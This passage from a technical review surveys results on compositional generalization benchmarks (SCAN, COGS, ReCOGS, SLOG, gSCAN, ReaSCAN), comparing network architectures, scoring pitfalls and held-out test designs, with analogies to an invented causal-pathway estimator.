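In the last of these splits, the training data included "jump around left", "jump left" and "jump right", and the same phrases with every other verb. Left and right behave identically throughout SCAN, so "jump around right" follows by analogy. The network failed almost completely. When the training data also included "around right" with the other three verbs, the network easily extended the phrase to "jump".

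One of the three verbs was nearly enough for the network, but a single extra verb adds about 1,100 commands to the training data. When Loula and colleagues added these commands gradually, accuracy reached about 70 per cent with 64 of them and peaked at 512. The network could copy a pattern from one verb to another, but it did not derive the pattern from the meanings of "around" and "right".

These results bear on how much of a causal chain to remove. Removing one pathway from the invented world is like holding out "jump around right", because similar pathways remain. Removing the whole link between drought and supplier failure is like holding out "around right". But SCAN's symmetry between left and right determines what "around right" means, whereas the invented world's other links may not be enough to infer how often a drought causes a supplier to fail.

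### Networks built for swapping verbs

Some of the improvement on "jump" came from using an off-the-shelf convolutional network, which processes a sentence in overlapping windows of neighbouring words. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, report that one scored 69.2 per cent on "jump" and 56.7 per cent on "around right". Its errors were spread evenly over the command words rather than concentrated on particular ones, such as "thrice". It carried out "jump left after walk" but failed on "jump left after run", although "walk" and "run" behave identically in SCAN.

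In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) built the intended solution into the network's structure by dividing the work between two streams. One translates each word without using the words around it, so "jump" becomes JUMP wherever it occurs. The other reads the whole command but affects the output only by choosing which word to translate next. Over 25 training runs, the median accuracy on "jump" was 91.0 per cent and the mean 78.4, because most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. When the first stream could also read neighbouring words, accuracy fell to 42.3 per cent.

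Li and colleagues used almost the same design and added noise and a penalty that limit how much information each stream can carry. Their network scored 98.8 per cent on "jump" with little variation between runs. They also stated the assumption behind it. Let X₁ be the information in a command about which actions to perform, and X₂ the information about their order. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the kinds of action in the output and their order. If Y₁ depends only on X₁, and Y₂ only on X₂, then

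P(Y₁, Y₂ | X₁, X₂) = P(Y₁ | X₁) · P(Y₂ | X₂).

A network can learn both factors on the right from familiar commands, even if X₁ and X₂ never occurred together in training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* describes every SCAN command as a template with blanks and words to fill them, so SCAN meets the condition by construction. Multiplying probabilities along a chain of causes depends on a similar assumption.

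*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) collects results for these and other systems. Accuracy is in per cent, and the figure for the two-stream network on "jump" is its median.

| System | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-best LSTM | 0.1 | 2.5 | 13.8 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional network | 69.2 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
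| Two-stream network (Russin and colleagues) | 91.0 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| Two-stream network (Li and colleagues) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| Equivariant | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 |
| Meta seq2seq | 99.9 | 99.9 | 16.6 |
| Synth | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LANE | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Several of these systems receive extra information or training. Equivariant is given a list of words that can replace one another. Meta seq2seq trains on versions of SCAN with shuffled meanings, in which "jump" might mean LOOK, and so learns to look meanings up in the examples it receives. Synth trains on related grammars and then writes out a symbolic grammar for SCAN. LANE works without either kind of help. One of its modules extracts parts of the command as short expressions with variables, and another translates them and stores the results in memory.

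Apart from Synth and LANE, no system in the table scored much above 20 per cent on length, including those that had practically solved "jump". Replacing "run" with "jump" leaves the template unchanged, so a network that can swap verbs can reuse a sequence of steps it already knows. A longer output requires more steps than any training example did. Hupkes and colleagues therefore treat recombining known parts and extending to greater lengths as different abilities and test them separately. A model that passes a test on new combinations of two causes might still fail on a chain of six.

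Scores on SCAN also predicted little about other tests. Furrer and colleagues tried Li and colleagues' network on CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a dataset of natural-language questions to translate into database queries. Its hard splits make the combinations in training and test as different as possible while keeping the individual parts about equally common in both. On those splits the network averaged 7.1 per cent, against 14.9 for an ordinary LSTM with attention. Rankings also changed between splits within SCAN. The Transformer beat the LSTM that was best overall by 53.3 to 2.5 per cent on "around right" but lost to it by 3.0 to 47.6 on "opposite right".

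The "jump" split is still hard for small Transformers trained from scratch, which scored zero in every condition that *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested. Pretraining changes this result, and *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) examines another possible remedy, adding up to 90 invented verbs to the training data. Pretraining has helped less on the length split. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and they scored only 12 to 23 per cent on it. The same models scored 69 to 79 per cent on the "turn left" split, below the recurrent networks of 2018.

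## COGS: known words and phrases in new grammatical positions

SCAN's "jump" split puts a single verb into new commands. English allows many more kinds of new combination, because a word or phrase can be the subject of one sentence and the object of another. *COGS* (Compositional Generalization Challenge based on Semantic Interpretation; Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests 21 of them. In one, "hedgehog" is a subject in training and an object in the test. In another, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are objects in training and subjects in the test. Networks did far worse on the phrases than on the single nouns, and researchers disagree about how much of that failure was due to the networks and how much to the format of the answers.

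### From a sentence to a logical form

A network trained on COGS reads an English sentence and writes its *logical form*, a formula that lists who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the right answer has four terms, in this order:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*cake(x_4)` | `x_4` is the cake |
| `hedgehog(x_1)` | `x_1` is a hedgehog |
| `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` | `x_2` is an event of eating, and the hedgehog is its agent, which does the eating |
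| `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` | In the same event, the cake is the theme, which undergoes the eating |

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so "hedgehog" is word 1, "ate" is word 2 and "cake" is word 4. An asterisk marks a noun with "the" instead of "a". Terms with an asterisk come first, each followed by a semicolon. The other terms come next, in order of their variable numbers and joined by AND. COGS uses exact match, so an answer with the right meaning gets no credit if it has a wrong number or two terms swapped.

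In the test, the network might read "The baby liked the hedgehog". It has to pair "hedgehog" with `x_4` and make it the theme, although in training "hedgehog" was always an agent near the start of the sentence.

### Twenty-one gaps in one training set

Kim and Linzen generated the sentences from a grammar with 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Its sentence types account for 70 to 80 per cent of the sentences in five collections of real English. They drew 30,000 different sentences and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for development and 3,000 for an ordinary test. They then added 140 single words with their meanings and 15 exposure examples to the training set, bringing it to 24,155 examples.

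A held-out word usually occurs in only one training sentence, as "hedgehog" does. By comparison, in an experiment that Kim and Linzen cite, children just under three years old used an invented verb in the passive after hearing it in eight different active sentences.

The generalization set has 1,000 sentences for each of the 21 cases. A network is trained once and then tested on all the cases, which fall into five groups.

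| What changes | Cases | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role of a word | 9 | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| The role of a phrase with a modifier | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
| The depth of nesting | 2 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor |
| The construction a verb appears in | 6 | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed |
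| The class of verb a noun appears with | 3 | The cobra helped a dog | The cobra froze |

In the last example, the cobra was an agent during training, but a cobra that freezes undergoes the freezing, so the right term is `freeze.theme`. The network can learn this from training sentences such as "The drink froze".

Eighteen of the cases test *lexical generalization*, which means using a known word in a known structure where it never appeared in training. The other three test *structural generalization*, which means using a known phrase structure in a position where it never appeared. One moves a phrase from object to subject. The other two test deeper nesting, one of prepositional phrases, as in the table, and one of clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Their test sentences have three to twelve levels of nesting, compared with at most two in training.

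The invented world with 48 pathways could include both lexical and structural holdouts. A lexical holdout would put drought into a chain where only storms and strikes appeared in training. A structural holdout would have one whole pathway trigger another, so that a blackout caused by a storm sets off a second disaster, even though every chain in training stopped at its first end state.

### Near-perfect on familiar sentences

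Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer, a left-to-right LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM from scratch. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last column is for networks trained with 100 exposure examples for each held-out word instead of one.

| Network | Ordinary test | Generalization set | Generalization set, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 35 | 63 |
| LSTM, left to right | 99 | 32 | 54 |
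| LSTM, both directions | 99 | 16 | 50 |

These are averages over five runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The seed hardly affected scores on the ordinary test, but on the generalization set the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 8 percentage points.

Accuracy also varied widely between cases. The Transformer scored 99 per cent when a verb known from active sentences appeared in the passive. It scored 87 per cent when a common noun moved from object to subject, but only 31 per cent when one moved from subject to object. Names were harder than common nouns, although their logical forms are simpler. The Transformer scored 45 per cent when a name moved from object to subject. All the networks scored zero or close to it on the three structural cases. The best result was 2 per cent, from the left-to-right LSTM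 on nested prepositional phrases, and every correct answer was at depth three, the shallowest tested.

A Transformer with about five times as many parameters averaged 20 per cent. Its runs had a standard deviation of 26 points, so the lower average is weak evidence that the larger size did harm. The larger size clearly didn't solve the problem, though. More exposure examples helped with words. After training on "shark" only as an isolated word, the Transformer's accuracy on "shark" as a subject rose from 17 to 83 per cent with the added examples. Accuracy on the structural cases stayed at or near zero, since their difficulty doesn't lie in any particular word.

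### What the training recipe concealed

Kim and Linzen stopped training once the error on ordinary development sentences had failed to improve for five checks in a row, a common practice called early stopping. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) found that this accounted for much of the low score. The networks soon reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary sentences, while their accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Turning off early stopping alone in the original code raised the Transformer's score from 35 to 65 per cent. The original setup was also so sensitive to the random seed that changing it from 1 to 2 reduced the score to 2.5 per cent.

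Csordás and colleagues reached 81 per cent by also keeping the learning rate constant, turning off a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, and changing how the network combines words with positions. A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and adds to it a second list that encodes the word's position. Accuracy depended heavily on the relative size of the two lists. It was 62 per cent with no scaling, 78 with the standard scaling of the word numbers, and 80 with the position numbers scaled down instead. Encoding the distance between words instead of their absolute positions raised accuracy only from 80 to 81 per cent, but on a version of SCAN's length split it raised a Transformer's accuracy from 30 to 72 per cent.

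All three scaling schemes scored 100 per cent on the ordinary development sentences, so nobody could have used that score to choose between them. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommended a separate development set of new combinations. A disaster estimator tuned only on familiar pathways would have the same problem, so its designer would need to hold out some pathways for development and others for the final test.

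The improvement was all in the lexical cases. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) reports that the improved Transformer scored 95 per cent on those cases and zero on each of the three structural ones. Because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a model can score 86 per cent overall without getting any new structure right.

### Variable numbers and the order of terms

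The number of a variable doesn't affect the meaning of a logical form. If every `x_1` became `x_46`, the formula would describe the same event. COGS scoring treats details like this as essential, and Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argued in *ReCOGS* that such details explain much of the failure on new structures.

The case in which a phrase moves to subject position shows how. In training, the network reads "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and learns to write

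`*cake(x_3); *plate(x_6); eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

The term `cake.nmod.on` means that the cake is on something. The phrase is an object, so a subject, a verb and an article come before "cake", and even in this short sentence "cake" is word 3. No noun with a prepositional phrase ever gets the number 1. The order of the terms depends on the numbers, so a term for the event, such as `eat.agent`, always precedes the term with `nmod`. For a test sentence such as "The cake on the plate froze", the right answer is

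`*cake(x_1); *plate(x_4); cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4) AND freeze.theme(x_5, x_1)`

The network now has to give the number 1 to a noun with a prepositional phrase and write the `nmod` term directly after the last semicolon. None of the 24,155 training examples required either. None of the erroneous predictions that Wu and colleagues examined had the `nmod` term in that place. The training data fit the rule that `nmod` terms never come first.

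Wu and colleagues tried to weaken this rule without showing the network a subject with a prepositional phrase. They moved some objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold", and inserted the filler word "um" in some sentences. Both changes alter the word positions and therefore the numbers. The Transformer's accuracy on this case rose from zero to 20.5 per cent, and the LSTM's rose to 8.7 per cent.

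They also added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects. This raised the Transformer to 24.7 per cent and the LSTM to 54.9, though *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* attributes the Transformer's gain to the greater variety of noun phrases, not to the numbering. When the new phrases used the same `nmod` symbol as prepositional phrases, the Transformer scored 82.7 per cent and the LSTM 88.7. That version was much easier because the training data now included `nmod` terms in subjects, and the network only had to extend them to "in", "on" and "beside".

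### Symbols that never occur in training

Deeper nesting creates a different difficulty. In "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table", the last noun is word 9, counting from 0. Each added phrase, such as "on the floor", raises the last noun's number by three. If the highest word number in the training data is 47, a longer test sentence may require 48 or more. A network learns a separate list of numbers for each output symbol. The list for a symbol that never occurs in training keeps its random starting values, so the network has not learned to connect the symbol 48 with word 48 of a sentence.

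Kim and Linzen foresaw this problem. They used word positions because arbitrary names would have been even harder, and they checked how much the new numbers mattered. Only 0.5 per cent of the errors on nested sentences had the right structure with wrong numbers. In 90.3 per cent of the errors, the output ended too early, so they concluded that length and depth were difficult even without the new numbers.

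Wu and colleagues then separated length from depth by adding up to 3,072 longer examples to the training data, none with deeper nesting than before. They made these by joining existing training examples end to end and renumbering the variables. Accuracy on both nesting cases rose well above the best published scores at the time, so the networks could handle more depth than the original test suggested. Joining examples supplies the missing variable numbers and also trains the network on long answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the missing numbers or the length had been the main obstacle.

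A disaster estimator that writes its probabilities as text could have the same problem. If the held-out pathway is rarer than anything in the training data, the correct probability may be smaller than any the model has learned to write. A failure could then reflect difficulty with the notation as much as the model's understanding of the mechanisms.

The "x" and the underscore in every variable were unnecessary, and removing them raised the Transformer's accuracy from 74 to 92 per cent on names that move from subject to object. In the original training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, does so only 4,279 times. A network trained on this data is therefore strongly biased towards writing a variable after a comma, even where a name is correct.

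The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, drops these symbols, includes the longer and reordered examples, and replaces the position numbers with random ones. It accepts any consistent renaming of the variables and any order of terms. For example, `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` matches `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, but `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` does not, because it might describe two different things.

ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall, though models no longer scored zero on any case. When Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, scores rose significantly, so the old numbering had blocked some answers and made others easier. On ReCOGS phrases that move to subject position, the LSTM scored 13.4 per cent and the Transformer 4.5 per cent. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* infers from results like these that success or failure on COGS may reflect how the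 dataset was built, making it hard to judge any model's real ability. These low ReCOGS scores suggest that much of the failure was real, although the zeros on COGS overstate it.

### The case for compositional parsers

To test whether the logical forms were the problem, Yao and Koller had already replaced them. In one version of COGS, the answer was the sentence's grammatical tree, and in another it was a list of each word's part of speech, with no variables. They trained T5 and BART, two pretrained Transformers, on each version and compared them with *structure-aware* models, which have some linguistic knowledge built in.

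Two of these models, LeAR and the AM parser, produce logical forms. They first predict a tree for the sentence and then compute its meaning from the meanings of its parts. The Berkeley parser is the corresponding model for grammatical trees. For parts of speech, Yao and Koller used a rule that gives each word the tag it had most often in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Answer format | Model | Phrase moves to subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | Lexical cases |
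|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| Logical form | AM parser | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Logical form | LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Grammatical tree | T5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| Grammatical tree | Berkeley parser | 84 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Parts of speech | T5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| Parts of speech | Most frequent tag | 92 | 98 | 100 | 92 |

T5's failure on parts of speech can't come from variable numbers. Its score of zero on phrases that move to subject position also can't come from length, because the training and test sentences in that case are equally long. The order of symbols may still matter. T5 tagged "on" as a verb in "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", presumably because a verb follows the subject in training.

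BART's errors seem to arise in the part of the network that generates the answer. Yao and Koller trained a small classifier to identify grammatical roles from BART's internal representation of a sentence. After training on some of the new structures, the classifier got 82 to 92 per cent of the sentences right in the three structural cases, so the representation contained the necessary information. When trained only on the original data, it scored zero on phrases that move to subject position. Giving BART the correct grammatical tree as input didn't help with these phrases.

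The networks did succeed when the task was to answer a question by copying part of the sentence. Asked what burned in "The cake on the plate burned", T5 was right every time. But a network could also get this right by copying everything to the left of the verb. Yao and Koller then wrote questions that this shortcut couldn't answer. In "Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked", the singular "was" shows that the plate, not the cakes, was cooked. After training on three of the four combinations of singular and plural, T5 correctly answered 22 per cent of the questions about the fourth.

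*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) draws the conclusion in its title from similar comparisons. In the AM parser used in the paper, a neural network assigns each word a small piece of a graph and predicts how the pieces connect. Fixed operations then assemble the pieces. One operation, Apply, fills an empty slot, such as the agent of "want", and another, Modify, attaches a description to a noun or verb. The same operation can attach a second phrase or a twelfth, so greater depth needs no new rule.

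The comparison favours the parsers in some ways. The terms in the AM parser's graph have no order, and a program restores the order afterwards, so the parser avoids the ordering problem that Wu and colleagues described. Its overall score of 98 per cent also depended on 100 exposure examples for each held-out word, pretrained word representations, and added information about the distance between words. Without the distance information, accuracy on nested prepositional phrases fell from 99 to 41 per cent. With one exposure example per word, the parser averaged only 78 per cent overall, mostly because it put the wrong words into correct structures. It still averaged about 90 per cent on the structural cases, so its strengths and weaknesses were nearly the reverse of the Transformer's.

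### More structures, and rules learned from data

The three structural cases in COGS are a narrow basis for a claim about whole classes of models. SLOG, a successor to COGS, has 17, and its scoring ignores variable names and the order of terms. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) compares results on SLOG. T5 and LLaMA, a larger pretrained language model, both score about 40 per cent, and the AM parser scores 70.8 per cent. On prepositional phrases, T5's accuracy falls from 93 per cent when they are nested three deep to 17 per cent when they are nested five to twelve deep, while the AM parser scores 100 per cent at both depths.

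Wei's own parser scores 90.7 per cent. Its rules specify whether a word combines with something on its left or its right, which the AM parser's operations do not. When both parsers used the same pretrained network, Wei's did better on all five cases in which a phrase changes position, by an average of 30 percentage points, and worse on all six that test depth of nesting, by an average of 32. The two parsers differ in other ways too, so direction may not be the only cause. Wei also chose the parser's categories to cover the constructions in SLOG, including four added for relative clauses and questions, so the parser's ability to generalize comes partly from those choices.

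Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, trained a small network to parse sentences using rules learned from data. The network repeatedly updates each word's state using only that word's previous state and those of its neighbours. It scored 100 per cent on nesting up to twelve levels deep but zero on subjects with prepositional phrases. In training, every modifier stood to the right of the verb, so it had no examples from which to learn a rule for modifiers on the left.

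The scores between these extremes also mixed success and failure. The network scored 41.4 per cent on questions containing nouns with modifiers. When Wei sorted the 1,000 test questions into ten grammatical patterns, the network got every question right in six patterns and every question wrong in the other four. A single average over held-out disaster pathways could hide the same split, with good estimates for some kinds of pathway and no useful estimate for the rest.

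## gSCAN: commands that depend on what is in the scene

In SCAN and COGS, the words of the input alone determine the right answer. Everyday language also depends on the surroundings. For example, which bottle is "the small bottle" depends on the other bottles on the table. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced gSCAN (grounded SCAN), which pairs SCAN's commands with scenes so that the same command requires different actions in different scenes. Researchers can use it to tell whether a network failed because it picked the wrong object or because it didn't know how to carry out the command.

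### Small circles and heavy squares

The scene is usually a six-by-six grid with an agent and up to twelve objects. Each object is a circle, square or cylinder, in one of four colours and one of four sizes. The network receives a coded description of every cell instead of a picture, along with a command such as "push the small red square cautiously", and must output the agent's sequence of actions. The six actions are walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. As in SCAN, an answer counts only if the whole sequence is right.

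A circle of size 2 is "the small circle" next to one of size 4 and "the big circle" next to one of size 1, so a network can't treat "small" as the name of a fixed size. Size also determines weight. Objects of size 1 and 2 are light and move one cell per push, while objects of size 3 and 4 are heavy and need two pushes per cell. The input doesn't label objects as heavy, so the network has to learn this from examples.

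Adverbs change the whole sequence of actions. To walk "cautiously", the agent looks both ways before each step by turning left, right, right and left. To walk "while spinning", it makes four left turns before each step. In SCAN, by contrast, replacing "walk" with "jump" changes only one symbol into another. Several of the networks that solved SCAN's "jump" split relied on such replacements.

### One training set for eight tests

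Lake and Baroni trained new networks for every SCAN split. gSCAN instead uses one training set of 367,933 demonstrations for eight tests, A to H, each of which differs from the training data in at most one systematic way. The same trained network is tested on all eight, so differences between its scores can't come from differences in training. Only the length test, I, has its own training set, with a larger grid.

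| Test | Held out of training | Related evidence in training | Baseline accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Random | Nothing systematic | Every command, in about 177 scenes on average | 97.7 |
| B. Yellow squares | Calling a target "the yellow square" | 16,725 examples that call it "the square", "the small square" or "the big square" | 55.0 |
| C. Red squares | Red squares as targets | Red squares in the background, and other red or square targets | 23.5 |
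| D. New direction | Targets south-west of the agent | Targets in every other direction | 0.0 |
| E. Relative size | Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 29,966 examples with the same circles under other descriptions, such as "the big circle" | 35.0 |
| F. Weight | Pushing a square of size 3 | 7,656 examples of pulling it, and circles and cylinders of the same weight | 92.5 |
| G. New adverb | "Cautiously", except for a few examples | Three other adverbs | 0.0 with 1 example, 4.6 with 50 |
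| H. Adverb and verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | More than 66,000 examples of each without the other | 22.7 |
| I. Length | Answers of more than 15 actions | Every command, with shorter answers | 2.1 |

In the baseline, a recurrent network encodes the command and a convolutional network encodes the grid. A second recurrent network, which can attend to both, outputs the actions. The baseline did well on F, where the right answer uses a familiar sequence of double pushes.

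The score of 55.0 per cent on B is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so at least one run must have scored above 75 per cent and at least one below 35. *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (Ruis and Lake, 2022) reports an average of 30.1 per cent over five more training runs of the same network. The training data evidently allow more than one interpretation of "the yellow square", and which one a network learns depends on chance. A single run of a disaster estimator could be misleading in the same way.

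Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA, which creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. It raised accuracy on C from 23.5 to 78.8 per cent, but its extra examples included 83,887 with a red square as the target, which the test was meant to hold out. The phrase "red square" was still missing from the commands, so the result shows some generalization, though of an easier kind.

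When several mechanism holdouts share one training set, the gaps they leave can overlap. In the invented world with 48 pathways, a designer might hold out two pathways that run from drought through supplier failure, one to water failure and one to a blackout. Droughts would then cause supplier failures in the training set only in cases that end in hospital closures, so each test would be harder than if its pathway were the only one held out.

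### What a guess is worth

The average score on C combines phrases that differ widely in how often a random pick would succeed. If the command says only "the square", the scene contains at most two objects, so a random pick succeeds half the time. The baseline scored 52.9 per cent on these commands. It scored 8.5 per cent on "the red square", where a random pick would succeed one time in six.

Test E shows why the number of objects isn't enough to work out the guess rate. When a command mentions size, colour and shape, every combination of colour and shape in the scene appears in two sizes. If the command refers to "the small red circle" and the scene has twelve objects, a network that picks at random has a one in twelve chance of being right. A network that can identify red circles but can't interpret "small" has to choose between only two objects, so it will be right half the time.

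The baseline scored 53 per cent on the commands in E that mention a colour. If it interpreted "small" correctly in a fraction k of these cases and picked one of the two circles at random in the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.53, so k is only 0.06. The network's attention supports this reading. Attention was highest on the correct object in 94 per cent of cases on the random test, but in only 4 per cent of the network's errors on E.

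The relevant guess rate is therefore that of a model that has learned everything except the held-out item. For a mechanism holdout, this would be a model that has learned every other pathway and assigns the held-out one a probability of zero. If such a model already scores well, the test provides little evidence about the held-out pathway.

### Finding the target without reaching it

Test D produced a different kind of failure, and the baseline got no answers right. The agent starts facing east. To reach a target to its south-west, it can turn left twice, walk west, turn left again and walk south, or it can turn right, walk south, turn right again and walk west. Training includes walking west and walking south, but no example with either sequence of turns and steps.

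On D, the network seemed to locate the target, because its attention was on the correct cell. It often walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to make the final turn. In 63 per cent of cases, it ended in the target's row or column. When it made an error on B, its attention was almost never on the correct object. The network therefore failed mainly at recognizing the target on B and mainly at acting on D, a difference that an exact-match score doesn't capture.

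Attention is indirect evidence, since a network can attend to a cell without using the information in it. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) checked more directly by comparing the agent's final position with the target's. The paper tested a Transformer in which the command and the scene attend to each other, so the network can use information about the red objects when processing the word "red", and vice versa. In the baseline, attention went only from the text to the scene.

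| Test | Whole sequence correct, per cent | Agent ended at the target, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| D. New direction | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| G. New adverb, one example | 0.0 | 97.9 |
| H. "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.2 | 88.2 |

On G, the agent nearly always reached the target but didn't move cautiously on the way. On D, it again often reached the correct row or column, but never both.

A disaster estimator can also fail in either way. It might miss the threat that a drought poses to the shared supplier, or it might estimate each step correctly and still give the wrong probability for the whole pathway. Asking it for the probability of each step would help distinguish these failures. If a model in the invented world gives 0.05 for the link from drought to supplier failure and 0.04 for the link from supplier failure to water failure, but zero for the whole pathway, it has learned the mechanisms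 but failed to combine them.

### What the Transformer solved

On the other five tests, the Transformer scored 99 per cent or more, with 99.9 on yellow squares, 99.3 on red squares and 99.0 on relative size. It had no parts designed for gSCAN, yet it beat several networks that had such parts, including the one in *Think before you act* (Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt, 2020), which first learns to identify the target and then to navigate to it. When Qiu and colleagues removed the attention between the command and the scene, accuracy fell to 31 per cent on yellow squares, 32 on red squares and 43 on relative size. Accuracy on the random test stayed near 97 per cent, so that test would hardly have revealed the advantage of this attention.

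The Transformer's success on relative size is relevant to the analogy's assumption that a part contributes the same thing in every combination. The effect of "small" varies with the scene but follows a constant rule, which the Transformer learned well enough to apply to circles it had never seen described as small. A model might similarly learn a mechanism whose strength depends on circumstances, provided the training data show those circumstances varying.

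*Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) attributes the difference between the solved and unsolved tests to the action sequences they require. The solved tests (B, C, E and F) combine inputs in new ways but require only familiar kinds of action sequence, whereas the unsolved tests (D, G and H) require sequences that the network has rarely or never produced. SCAN's "turn left" and "jump" splits differed in a similar way.

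The Transformer also needed a lot of data to succeed. Although gSCAN's commands use only 18 words, its accuracy on most tests fell considerably when Qiu and colleagues trained it on less than about 40 per cent of the examples, or roughly 145,000. They then removed one shape, one colour and one adverb, which left about 110,000 examples, and the network needed more than 80 per cent of them. They suggest that it needed a larger share because a smaller vocabulary gives it fewer combinations to learn from.

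### Harder scenes and longer descriptions

Since recognition seemed nearly solved, Qiu and colleagues made it harder with commands that locate the target relative to another object, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". Each scene includes a decoy, for instance a blue square north of some other object, so a network can't identify the target from the first half of the description alone. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) later tested a modified Transformer on the same splits. The model encodes the row and column of each cell directly, and applies self-attention within the command and within the scene before cross-attention between them. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

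| Held out of training | gSCAN baseline | Transformer of Qiu and colleagues | The same, without attention between text and scene | Transformer of Sikarwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 86.5 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 99.9 |
| Red squares, as target or reference | 40.1 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 98.6 |
| Green squares together with blue circles | 86.1 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 99.9 |
| Yellow squares as targets | 5.5 | 49.6 | 10.8 | 99.7 |
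| Targets directly north of the reference | 81.4 | 59.3 | 86.3 | 99.5 |
| Targets south-west of the reference | 81.8 | 49.5 | 87.1 | 96.5 |

Attention between text and scene, which had helped so much on gSCAN, lowered accuracy in the last two rows, although it slightly raised accuracy on familiar relations. Qiu and colleagues suspect the network fitted the training data too closely. The last row also confirms the distinction between recognition and action. The modified Transformer found targets south-west of another object 96.5 per cent of the time, but the same design trained on gSCAN scored zero on walking south-west.

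*ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) found that gSCAN was too easy in other ways. Word order doesn't matter, because a command like "walk to the red square cautiously" is still clear when its words are shuffled. Only 62.7 per cent of the examples in the yellow-square test require both the colour and the shape to identify the target. In the others, a network could go to the only yellow object, or the only square, without combining the two words. Most of the other objects in a scene also have too little in common with the target for a network to mistake them for it.

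ReaSCAN, a revised version of gSCAN, adds descriptions such as "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". Its scenes contain decoys, which are objects a model would choose if it made a particular mistake. One kind matches the target except for its colour, shape or size, another fits only part of the description, and a third would be the target if the words came in a different order. When each command included two conditions like "in the same row as the small green square", the gSCAN baseline scored 52.8 per cent with these decoys and 89.8 per cent with random objects in their place.

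The repairs also lowered scores on the held-out combinations. A network that represents the scene's objects as a graph scored 99.1 per cent on gSCAN's yellow squares and 80.3 on its red squares, but 92.3 and 42.1 on ReaSCAN's versions of these tests. Sikarwar and colleagues' Transformer scored 99.6 and 93.1 on the ReaSCAN versions. Identifying the target was still the main difficulty, since the same Transformer scored 99.9 per cent on every ReaSCAN test once it received the target's location.

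Accuracy on one ReaSCAN test remained at 27.3 per cent, and Sikarwar and colleagues argue that the test is at fault. In training, commands with two conditions join them with "and", so both apply to the target, as in "the cylinder that is in the same column as the circle and in the same row as the square". The test replaces "and" with a second "that is", so the second condition applies to the circle instead. Nothing in the training data shows this difference. When the researchers replaced "and" with "that is" in other test commands, the Transformer's answers stayed the same 93.5 per cent of the time. After they changed the training data to show the difference, Transformers could handle the more deeply nested descriptions.

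### Later attempts at the three hard tests

*Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) presents the first method to make any progress on walking south-west. The method connects small networks according to the grammatical structure of the command, and it scored 11.5 per cent.

In *Recursive Decoding*, by Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022), the network predicts one action at a time. After each action, a program updates the grid and gives the network the new scene. Once the agent has walked far enough west, the target lies directly to the south, which is a familiar situation. Updating the scene alone raised accuracy on D only to 3.1 per cent. Setzler and colleagues also randomized the direction the agent faces at the start, so that a sequence of actions that leads north-east from one starting direction leads south-west from another.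 With both changes, accuracy rose to 43.6 per cent. With random starting directions but no scene updates, it was 0.3 per cent.

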